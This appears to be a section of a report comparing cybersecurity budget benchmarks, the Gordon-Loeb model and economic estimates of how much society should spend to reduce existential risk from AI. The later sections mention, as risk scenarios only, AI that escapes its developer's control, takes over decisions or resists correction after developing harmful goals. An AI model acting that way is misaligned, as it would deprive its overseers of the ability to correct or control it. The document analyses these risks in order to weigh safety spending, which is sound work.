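The *2025 Security Budget Summary Report*, by IANS and Artico Search, puts average security spending at 10.9% of IT spending and 0.69% of revenue. The two firms surveyed 587 chief information security officers between April and August 2025, of whom 88% worked in the United States and 42% in finance or technology. No outside sponsor paid for the survey, but both firms benefit when security budgets grow, because IANS sells advice to security chiefs and Artico Search recruits them.

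The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has no such interest. Its survey, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), found that security took 9% of IT budgets in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. For shops, restaurants and hotels, the best recent source is *CISO Benchmark 2026* (RH-ISAC and IANS, 2026). RH-ISAC is an association through which those businesses share information about attacks.

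| Survey | Who answered | Budget year | Share of IT budget | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS and Artico Search | 587 security chiefs, mostly in the US | 2025 | 10.9% | 0.69% |
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 professionals in critical EU sectors, 83% at large enterprises | 2024 | 9% | – |
| RH-ISAC and IANS | 201 security chiefs in retail and hospitality | 2025 | 5.8% | 0.75% |

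Retailers spend about half the average share of their IT budgets on cybersecurity, but part of that gap comes from how the retail figure was calculated. RH-ISAC and IANS asked security chiefs to choose a range, then averaged the midpoints. They left out the 19% who chose the top range, "more than 10%", because it has no midpoint. Counting those answers as exactly 10% would raise the retail average from 5.8% to about 6.6%, and the true figure must be higher still.

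The retail answers are also inconsistent. Average IT spending was 3.9% of revenue and average security spending was 0.75%, which would make security 19% of IT spending, over three times the reported share. RH-ISAC and IANS suspect that many people estimated their answers, and advise readers to treat the figures as a rough indication.

Security's share of IT spending can also fall while security spending rises. In the IANS surveys, the average share rose from 8.6% in 2020 to 11.9% in 2024, then fell to 10.9% in 2025, although security budgets grew by 4% that year. A single company matching those figures would have increased its IT spending by about 13.5%. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), a survey of 355 security chiefs at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, attributes the falling share to AI and other infrastructure, which are absorbing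 much of the growth in IT budgets.

Security spending as a share of revenue also varies with company size. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that security budgets in the 2026 IANS survey ranged from about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion. That is about 1% of revenue for a company with $100 million in revenue and perhaps 0.3% for one with just over $10 billion. Big companies can spread the cost of one security team over far more sales.

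A survey's sponsor can matter more than any of this. In *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*, Lagonsin (2026) reports IANS figures showing that security budgets grew by an average of 5% in 2026 and that only 45% of organizations increased theirs. In *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list*, Tarre (2026) reports on a survey for Exabeam, which sells security software. In that survey, 95% of organizations planned to raise their 2026 budgets and 74% expected growth of at least 10%. The IANS figures are for actual budgets in the United States, while Exabeam's survey asked 750 people at large organizations in several countries about plans. Those differences explain some of the gap, but a vendor can also use reports of rising budgets to promote its products.

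### Do bigger budgets prevent breaches?

The surveys offer little evidence that a higher share leads to fewer or cheaper breaches. When ENISA asked organizations what their security spending had achieved, 41% said stronger risk management and 35% said faster or more accurate detection of incidents. But these are the organizations' opinions of their own spending, and ENISA did not ask what breaches had cost them.

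The retail survey comes closer to a test. Between 2024 and 2025, average security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue, while the companies' average scores on a standard US framework of security practices did not change. Their security chiefs had expected the scores to improve and now predict an 11% rise for 2026. This is weak evidence against the spending, because a new system may take more than a year to install and the scores measure practices rather than breaches.

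Even good data on breaches would be easy to misread, because the companies attackers target most also have the most reason to spend on security. Suppose a bank spends 12% of its IT budget on security, faces 100 serious attacks a year and stops 95. A gravel company spends 3%, faces two and stops one. The bank has five breaches and the gravel company has one, so a simple comparison would make it look as if security spending causes breaches.

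A better test would follow the many companies whose budgets changed for reasons unrelated to the threat. The journalist Martin Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that 78% of security chiefs with shrinking budgets in 2026 cited companywide cost-cutting. If those companies later suffered more breaches than similar companies that had kept their budgets, the difference would be some evidence of the value of the money they cut. Even then, the cuts might not explain the whole difference, because a company in financial trouble may be neglecting other things besides security.

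### Why the average is not an optimum

The reasons security chiefs give for their budgets suggest that not every company weighs the cost of security against the losses it prevents, so average spending may not be a good guide. In retail and hospitality, those expecting an increase most often cited company growth (37%) and the usual annual change (34%). Only 20% mentioned increased risk, and 7% an incident or breach. In the EU's critical sectors, 70% named compliance with regulations as a main driver.

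*AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes IANS's conclusion that ownership and financial performance matter most for budget growth. Security budgets grew by an average of 14% at companies backed by venture capital and 1% at government bodies. Start-ups often grow fast and so have more to protect each year, but it is hard to believe that the threat to government computers barely grew.

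Benchmarks can also become circular. IANS and Artico Search advise security chiefs to research budget trends, "such as those offered in this report", before asking for money. If every company set its budget by last year's average, the average would stay the same even if it was far too low or too high.

The typical budget doesn't buy thorough protection. Philippou and colleagues found that 28% of organizations take more than three months to fix critical vulnerabilities, and that 30% had not tested or assessed their security in the past year. In the 2025 IANS survey, only 11% of security chiefs thought they had enough staff. Most managers would like more staff, so that last figure deserves some scepticism. The slow repairs are stronger evidence, but they don't prove that budgets are too small, since the cause may be a shortage of skilled people or an old system that the organization is afraid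 to switch off.

An average is still useful for identifying spending that needs an explanation. A bank that spends 1% of its IT budget on security when similar banks spend 10% should be able to explain why. Using a share as a target causes problems. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that at least 15% of the government's IT budget should go to cybersecurity (IANS News, *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity*, 2026; the Indian news agency is unrelated to the American research firm). Krishnan also wanted security built into systems from the start, which is sensible. But a well-designed system may need less separate spending on security, which would make the 15% harder to reach.

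RH-ISAC and IANS found that some security chiefs had moved items such as compliance checks to other departments' budgets. The work continued, but security's share of the companies' IT spending fell.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published their model in 2002 to answer the question that the surveys leave open, namely how much protection is worth buying. A company has a probability *v* of suffering a breach, which would cost it *L*. If it spends an additional *z* on security, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The company chooses *z* to maximize the net benefit:

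net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

The first part is the expected loss the spending prevents, and the second is the spending itself. As in the cost-benefit rule from the start of the report, the best *z* is where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one more dollar of expected loss.

Suppose a company has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost $20 million, so its expected loss is $10 million. Suppose also that spending lowers the probability according to

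*S* = *v* ÷ (1 + *z*/$1 million)

The first million dollars then halves the risk, and each later million reduces it by less. If the company spends *z* million dollars, its remaining expected loss is 10 ÷ (1 + *z*) million dollars, and another dollar of spending reduces that loss by 10 ÷ (1 + *z*)² dollars. This reduction equals one dollar when 1 + *z* is the square root of 10, or about 3.16. The company should therefore spend about $2.16 million, which is 22% of its original expected loss.

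| Spending | Chance of a breach | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $1 million | 25% | $5 million | $6 million |
| $2.16 million | 15.8% | $3.16 million | $5.32 million |
| $3.68 million | 10.7% | $2.14 million | $5.82 million |
| $9 million | 5% | $1 million | $10 million |

At the best level of spending, the company still has nearly a one-in-six chance of a breach. It could cut that to 5% by spending $9 million, but it would then be no better off than if it had spent nothing.

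### Where the 37% comes from

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of formulas for *S*, one of which includes the formula above. For both, the best spending never exceeds 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37%, as *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) recounts. (The number *e*, about 2.718, is the base of natural logarithms.)

The limit follows from a particular kind of diminishing returns, in which each dollar removes no larger a *percentage* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Let *x* be the fraction of the original risk that remains at the best level of spending, and *R* the remaining expected loss in dollars. The next dollar prevents one dollar of loss, so it removes a fraction 1/*R* of what remains. Every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Cutting the risk to *x* therefore took at most *R* × ln(1/*x*)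 dollars, and since *R* is *x* times the original expected loss,

*z* ≤ *x* × ln(1/*x*) × original expected loss

The share, *x* × ln(1/*x*), is largest when the remaining risk *x* is 1/*e*, and its value there is also 1/*e*.

The limit cannot hold for every way in which spending might reduce risk. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a case that met Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and justified spending up to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing the conditions slightly, he got arbitrarily close to 100%. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) nevertheless credits Baryshnikov with a 2012 proof that the limit holds in full generality.

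For example, suppose a company has ten separate security holes, each responsible for $1 million of expected loss and each costing $900,000 to close. Each is worth closing, so the company should spend $9 million to close all ten, or 90% of its expected loss. The first repair removes 10% of the remaining risk and the last removes all of it, so the returns do not diminish in the way that the limit requires.

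The limit can also fail when attackers react to defences. Gordon and Loeb's formulas don't include an attacker who makes decisions. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds one, and in its model a company's best spending can be as high as the entire loss from a breach. The best spending can also jump from nothing to that full amount after a small change in how vulnerable the company is. Suppose a gang will keep attacking until it succeeds, unless defences costing $15 million make the attack unprofitable. If a breach would cost $20 million, the company should spend the full $15 million, or 75% of its expected loss, because spending $14 million would not prevent the breach.

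### A ceiling on worthwhile spending

Where the limit does hold, any budget above 37% of the expected loss is too high, but the best budget may be lower than 37%. If the company in the example had spent up to the limit, it would have spent $3.68 million, and the last $1.5 million would have prevented only about $1 million of expected loss. With that formula, the best budget never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, and it is zero if the expected loss is below $1 million.

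A larger expected loss can even call for a smaller budget. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) uses the model to show that the best extra spending can be zero both for companies that are already quite safe and for highly vulnerable ones. Gordon and Loeb's other family of formulas produces this result. Take

*S* = *v* raised to the power (1 + *z*/$5 million)

and a loss of $20 million. A company with a 40% chance of a breach expects to lose $8 million and should spend about $2.1 million. A company with a 90% chance expects to lose $18 million and should spend nothing, because its defences are so poor that each dollar makes too little difference. Such a company might do better to stop storing the data that attackers want.

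The limit also applies only to spending on top of a company's existing protection. A company may have a small remaining expected loss because it already spends a great deal on good defences. Its total security budget could then exceed 37% of that remaining loss without being wasteful.

### When outsiders bear the loss

The company in Gordon and Loeb's model counts only its own losses, but when thieves steal a hospital's records, the patients suffer too. Gordon and colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include losses to outsiders. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups*, they found that this raises the best level of spending by at most 37% of outsiders' expected losses. The best level of spending for society is therefore at most about 37% of the expected losses of the company and outsiders combined.

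The company in the earlier example has a 50% chance of losing $20 million. If a breach would also cost its customers $180 million, the combined expected loss is $100 million. The same formula for *S* gives a best spending level of $9 million for the company and its customers together, compared with $2.16 million for the company alone. The extra $6.84 million prevents about $19.5 million of expected loss to customers but only $2.2 million to the company. Spending $9 million would leave the owners no better off than spending nothing extra on security, so they have no financial reason to go that far unless the law or their customers make them.

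The gap is wider for the invented AI lab, whose owners can lose at most $500 billion in a $10 trillion disaster. If the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, the owners' expected loss is $500 million, and they should spend at most about $184 million to reduce it. The limit for society as a whole is about $3.7 billion. The lab spends $300 million on safety research, which is more than its owners could justify by their own losses but less than a tenth of society's limit.

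### How far the comparison holds for AI

Security teams and AI labs both face attackers who adapt, so last year's record may be a poor predictor of next year's threat. Cybersecurity is a better reference class than aviation in this respect.

But hackers can also choose another victim, so a company with better security than its peers may divert attacks to them. This gives it a reason to compare its budget with theirs. Similarly, a criminal who fails to misuse one lab's model can try another's. The same isn't true of a model that escapes its own developer's control, which is just as dangerous even if every rival has spent less on preventing it.

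The bigger difference is that an AI lab has to pay for research directly, because it cannot buy a finished method for controlling very capable models from a supplier. In 2026, staff took about 37% of the average security budget and software 35%, and most of that money pays for running safeguards. Companies that sell security products do most of the research behind those safeguards, and customers pay for it through the price. If security takes 10% of IT spending, a third of that goes to software, and software makers spend a fifth of their sales on research, that research would come to about 0.7% of the customers' IT spending.

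AI labs also spend an unusually large share of their revenue on IT. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first half of 2026 was $8.945 billion, or 55% of its revenue, whereas the two IANS averages imply that an ordinary company spends about 6% of revenue on IT. If all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure counts as IT, the benchmark of 10.9% of IT spending comes to $975 million over those six months. The benchmark of 0.69% of revenue comes to $112 million. The illustrative $0.58 billion for Anthropic's safety research is well below the first figure and about five times the second, even though both benchmarks come from the same survey.

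The averages are better suited to judging how well a lab protects its own computers, including the files that contain its models, because this is ordinary cybersecurity and much of it uses ordinary products. A frontier lab should probably still expect to spend more than a retailer, because hostile governments have more interest in stealing its models than in stealing a retailer's data.

The Gordon-Loeb model fits AI better than the averages do, because it accounts for what the spending achieves. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, already apply it to controls on what an AI agent may do, which are safeguard operations. Research is harder to fit into the model, which covers a single period with fixed probabilities, because a new kind of AI model could suddenly make a useful finding worthless. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context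 of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and allows for new technologies that change what a given amount of spending achieves. A version for AI would need at least these two features.

A lab using the model would also need a formula for *S*. A security chief can make a reasonable guess at how much a tool reduces risk because other companies have used it against real attacks, but no lab has comparable experience of how much its research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. With the halving formula used earlier for the invented lab, the best budget reaches the $3.7 billion ceiling when each halving of the risk costs about $2.5 billion, and is smaller at any other cost. Until someone can estimate that cost, the lab cannot use the model to decide whether to spend $3 billion or nothing.

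## Expected damage: how much a society should pay to lower the risk

The Gordon-Loeb model compares security spending with the money a company might lose. If a disaster could kill everyone, most of the loss is lives, so economists need a price for a small change in the risk of death. US government agencies already use one, called the value of a statistical life. It is the amount people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 10,000, the value is $10 million, the total they would pay to prevent one death on average.

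Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* how governments estimate the value of a statistical life. US agencies mainly look at how much more employers pay for dangerous work, while European agencies tend to ask people directly how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

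At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Research costing $1 billion pays for itself if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than

$1 billion ÷ $3.4 quadrillion ≈ 0.00003 percentage points

or about one in 3.4 million. The same sum for 1% of US GDP a year over ten years, roughly $3.1 trillion, gives about 0.09 percentage points. If the chance of extinction is 1%, that much spending has to remove nearly a tenth of it. Both sums leave out foreigners and future generations, who would lower the hurdle.

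### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% from Covid-19. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so Jones suggests a similar effort could be worthwhile.

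Jones admits that the analogy is limited, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper by Jones and two colleagues found that society would have been willing to pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Jones does not mention another problem with the comparison. Covid killed 1.3 million Americans, about 0.4% of the population, so a figure near 0.3% describes the risk that remained despite the lost output. The 4% of GDP was given up to prevent further deaths, and Jones does not say how many it prevented.

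The value of a statistical life is a better starting point. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones estimates that if the danger is up to 20 years away, people could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no one knows how to do, so Jones builds a model in which spending removes only part of it.

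In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which means anything that lowers the risk of extinction. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts several years. The person chooses *x* to maximize

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consuming now, *δ*(*x*) is the chance of extinction, *V* is the value of the life that remains afterwards, and *β* discounts that value because it lies in the future. At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs as much satisfaction today as it adds by making survival more likely. Jones rearranges this condition into

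mitigation ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption. At $10 million, it is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, which both look cautious, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

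For a fuller answer Jones needs a formula for how risk responds to money:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Without any mitigation the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of it, and *α* sets how fast. In the baseline case the initial risk is 1%, half of it is avoidable, the period is ten years, and spending one full year's GDP removes half of the avoidable part. The formula then becomes

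risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^(years of GDP spent)

With these numbers, Jones finds the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, and to 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes a fifth of the avoidable risk instead of half. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation includes one future generation the size of today's population.

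Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2%, the avoidable share from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. It was zero in 33.1% of them, typically because a low risk coincided with ineffective spending. The widely quoted claim that society should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on the problem comes from these simulations.

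### A problem with the units

The baseline result fails a simple check, using this reference's own arithmetic. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years would cost the typical person in the model, who consumes $56,000 a year, about $88,000 and lower that person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at $7.5 million by the time the danger arrives, because a 40-year-old will then have 30 years left instead of 40. At that value, the reduction in risk is worth $25,000, much less than it costs.

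The first year's GDP spent on lowering the risk is a bad bargain too. According to Jones's slides from August 2025, it lowers the baseline risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth about $19,000 a person and costs $56,000.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of periods. Income and spending in the model cover ten years at a time, but Jones enters the value of life as a multiple of a *single* year's consumption. After adjustments for age and discounting, that multiple is about 122. It should be 12.2 when measured in ten-year periods, so using 122 gives every life saved ten times the weight it should have. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, restates the model in dollars and gives baseline spending as 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000 a person. That is one year's spending, but the fall in risk that Jones attributes to it requires ten years'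 spending.

The table compares the best annual spending under the two ways of valuing life. Jones reports the middle column's figures for risks of 0.5%, 1% and 2% and for the future generation. The other two figures come from putting higher risks into the same formula.

| Chance of extinction without mitigation | Life valued in single years | Life valued in ten-year periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
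| 1% (baseline) | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |

With consistent units, the first dollar of mitigation in the baseline case returns about 42 cents, so the best budget is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only once the risk passes about 2.4%, and the risk must reach 10% to justify the original 15.8%. Changing the period to five or 20 years doesn't make spending worthwhile in the baseline case. But if AI made the rest of a person's life worth about 2.4 times Jones's figure, the first dollar would break even at a 1% risk.

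With the correction, a rough calculation over Jones's ranges suggests that more than four-fifths of the simulation runs would also call for no spending. Averaging the runs is a slightly odd way to advise a government, because each run gives the best budget for someone who already knows the risk and how well mitigation works, while a government has to choose one budget without knowing either. Over Jones's baseline ranges, the government's first dollar would return about 52 cents on average, so it should still spend nothing. But over the 0–10% range for the risk that Jones also tried, the first dollar would return about $2.60. Anyone who puts the risk at 5% or more can therefore accept the correction and still favour a very large budget.

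The published version probably keeps the original units, although its public summary doesn't confirm this. Jones still concludes in the chapter's abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, and his August slides repeat the earlier results. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school in January, reports that spending in the simulations averages slightly above 8% of GDP and is zero in about a third of them.

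### A case for a smaller sum

Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to defend a much cheaper programme. They propose that the US government spend less than $400 billion over a decade on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect this to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points.

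Their calculation is cautious at nearly every step. If at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people die, an American's chance of being among them is at least 5/9. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points therefore saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes ten years later, and they discount it at 7% a year:

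$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The programme passes the cost-benefit test even if only Americans alive today count, since they would receive about 80% of the benefit. With numbers the paper calls more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

Shulman and Thornley reach the 0.1 points by judgment rather than calculation, however. They ask the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and estimate that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. That is plausible for the whole package, but AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of it. Most of the rest pays for protection against pandemics, which they think is worth the money even if it only prevents outbreaks as bad as Covid. The package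 would therefore pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI work achieved nothing.

The AI part alone needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000, to be worth $10 billion on their cautious figures. This claim seems much easier to defend than Jones's, but it supports a budget of only about $1 billion a year, compared with more than $310 billion for 1% of US GDP.

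Neither analysis relies on the welfare of people who don't yet exist. Shulman and Thornley leave it out on purpose. They argue that if the loss of all future generations would be an overwhelming moral disaster, a government should impose extreme burdens on living people for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

### How much risk to accept

Budgeting for mitigation assumes that somebody will build very capable AI anyway. Economists have also asked what chance of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits. The August slides describe earlier work in which Jones imagined AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The acceptable chance depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. Under one standard assumption, they should accept a 33% risk. If the value falls faster (Jones compares this to buying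 a fourth flat-screen television), the limit drops to 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates from disease, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25%, since they would be trading one risk of death for another.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question without treating the danger as a single event. AI that takes over important decisions might have harmful goals from the start, or it might begin with good ones and later resist correction when circumstances change. They write the total probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of human control, as

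*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

where *p*₁ is the chance that someone develops AI able to do all economically valuable work, *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over, *p*₃ the chance that its goals are wrong at the outset, and *p*₄ the chance that it cannot be corrected later. Setting all four to 50% gives 19%. If research then halved *p*₃, the total would fall only to about 16%, because AI that started with good goals could still go wrong afterwards. Research on one route to disaster may achieve less than it first appears to.

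Growiec and Prettner find that if AI carries a risk of extinction that cannot be eliminated, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop it at all. The result reverses only if satisfaction from consumption can grow without limit, so that immense wealth outweighs the chance of losing everything. A larger safety research budget is not enough if, for example, the acceptable risk is 2% and the best research would leave the risk at 5%.

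### Whose probability?

Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of almost 10,000. The table uses figures that Growiec and Prettner took from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most capable AI. The last column gives the value of removing one-hundredth of each risk, assuming that each American life is worth $10 million and that doom means death.

| Who | Chance of doom | Value of removing one-hundredth of it |
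|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Under 0.01% | Under $3.4 billion |
| Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) | 0.38% | $129 billion |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | $6.8 trillion |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% | $17 trillion |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% | Over $32 trillion |

Everyone except LeCun would have to value even this slight improvement at more than $100 billion. Discounting lowers these figures if the danger is far away. A disaster 50 years from now counts for about a quarter as much as one today at a 3% discount rate, and about a thirtieth as much at 7%.

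The estimates are also easy to misuse because their time horizons differ. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline and too low to justify any spending in the corrected model. Spending becomes worthwhile in that model at 2.4% a decade, or about 21% a century. Someone who mistook Ord's 10% for a ten-year risk would get a budget of 15.8% of GDP instead of zero.

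Jones draws support from a survey in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Lashkari doubts that such answers are reliable enough for this use, because people tend to overstate small probabilities and to think of dangers they have heard about recently, and the wording of a question can sway them. Lashkari also quotes critics of the survey, including the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of its questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. Even Shulman and Thornley, who rely on published estimates, note that slight changes in a question's wording changed researchers' answers implausibly in an earlier survey.

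A more basic objection is that the danger is speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and distract from surveillance and the concentration of power. Shulman and Thornley concede that AI is the most speculative of their three risks, and that nobody can estimate the probability of a global catastrophe from past frequency because none has happened. They point instead to trends in AI capability and to systems that have learned goals their designers didn't intend. This evidence makes a probability of zero hard to defend, but it isn't enough to choose between 0.1% and 10%.

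Uncertainty about the risk can be a reason to spend more. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means planning for the worst probability one considers plausible. If the plausible range is 0.1–10%, a cautious planner would use 10%. But the same caution about the effectiveness of research is a reason to spend less, since in the worst plausible case research achieves nothing.

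A higher probability of doom does not always justify a bigger safety budget, just as highly vulnerable companies in the Gordon-Loeb model should not always spend more on security. Yudkowsky could, without contradicting himself, put the risk above 95% and think most safety research is a waste of money because the problem is too hard.

### What the first billion buys

Jones's risk formula assumes that each year's worth of GDP spent on reducing AI risk halves the avoidable risk that remains. Under this assumption, the first $1 billion does surprisingly little, lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.00001 percentage points, which is less than half the reduction needed to justify the cost. Returns diminish slowly, and the trillionth dollar removes 98% as much risk as the first.

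That would be strange for research. A field with a few hundred people usually has cheap experiments left to run, which it has presumably run by the time it has spent a trillion dollars. Jones chose the curve to describe spending on the scale of a whole economy, so it is a poor guide to spending on the scale of today's laboratories.

Jones's shorter calculation implies a very different curve. With an effectiveness of 0.01, every doubling of the budget removes about 0.7% of the remaining risk, whether the increase is from $1 billion to $2 billion or from $100 billion to $200 billion. If the risk is 1%, each doubling is worth about $235 billion. The best total budget is then 0.01 × 1% × $3.4 quadrillion, which is $340 billion, or $34 billion a year for ten years. With consistent units, that is about a tenth of the spending implied by Jones's 1.8%.

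Both curves use the same 1% risk and value of life, but one gives a budget of zero and the other $34 billion a year. Economic theory gives no basis for choosing between them. The 37% ceiling from the Gordon-Loeb model doesn't narrow the range, because it is about $12.5 trillion for a 1% risk.

Extra safety research could do harm. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) pointed out that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. For example, work that serves both safety and capability could speed up the race to build the next model. Jones's simulations include research that barely works but none that does harm. If a tenth of projects were harmful, a funder would do better to identify and drop them than to double the budget.

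### What people pay to avoid extinction

Every calculation so far treats the end of humanity as a large number of separate deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) doubts that people's behaviour supports this. Chevalier looks at asteroids, which could also destroy a city or a civilization. Governments have a fairly well-defined remedy for them. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a harmless asteroid by hitting it with a spacecraft.

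Chevalier guesses that NASA's work has halved the danger, which lowers each American's chance of dying in such a collision by about 12 in a million over ten years. With 340 million Americans, that saves about 4,000 lives on average. The work cost around $3 billion, so the government acted as if a life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of Jones's figure. Few people seem to object to the programme, since only 9% of American adults in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey thought NASA should not do this work.

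This evidence shows what governments do, and they may be wrong. Chevalier suggests that the public might truly mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or might be bad at judging very small probabilities. If the second explanation is correct, low spending on asteroids is no reason to spend little on AI. Even at $0.75 million a life, $1 billion of research pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.0004 percentage points. Chevalier's discount therefore greatly weakens the case for spending 8% of GDP but hardly affects the case for spending another billion dollars.

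Chevalier also compares who benefits. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves and those around them, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. Research that prevents extinction protects every country, including those that paid nothing. The United States is large enough that it can still have reason to pay, since the break-even calculation counts only American lives. For a country of 5 million people, the research would have to reduce the risk by 68 times as much to break even, or 0.002 percentage points for each $1 billion, so small countries have good reason to wait for somebody else to pay. Chevalier estimates that Europe already spends about half as much per person on asteroids as the United States does, and other countries spend almost nothing.

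### Research is only part of mitigation

Jones's figures cover all kinds of mitigation, and Jones doesn't say how much of the money should go to research. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, supposes the money would pay for lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties as well as for computer scientists and computing power. The slides mention slowing down and concentrating on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research.

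The column compares the $300 billion implied by Jones's 1% with Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million, or 0.03% as much, on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. Spending is far below $300 billion, but the ratio overstates the gap because McAleese worked from databases of grants, which leave out most of what frontier labs spend on their own research. Anthropic alone may have spent several times $100 million in the first half of 2026. The shortage of researchers also limits how fast spending could grow, since $310 billion a year would be more than $500 million for each of the 600 or so technical safety workers.

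Slowing down also has different downsides from hiring researchers. In Jones's model, mitigation uses up income but leaves the development of AI unchanged. Lashkari objects that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how fast companies develop AI, so a government can't choose mitigation and the pace of development separately. A year's delay might cost little in wages but a great deal in lost growth. If very capable AI would cure diseases, some people would also die during the delay who would otherwise have lived to be cured. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only people alive now, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

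Delay and research can also make each other more valuable. Safety researchers can achieve more with two years before a dangerous model arrives than with two months, while a pause in which nobody learns anything only postpones the danger. How to split a mitigation budget between them depends on how fast research progresses, which none of these models estimates, so a government that accepted Jones's 1% of GDP could reasonably spend a tenth of that money on research or nearly all of it.

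## Dividing a lab's compute between safety, capability and customers

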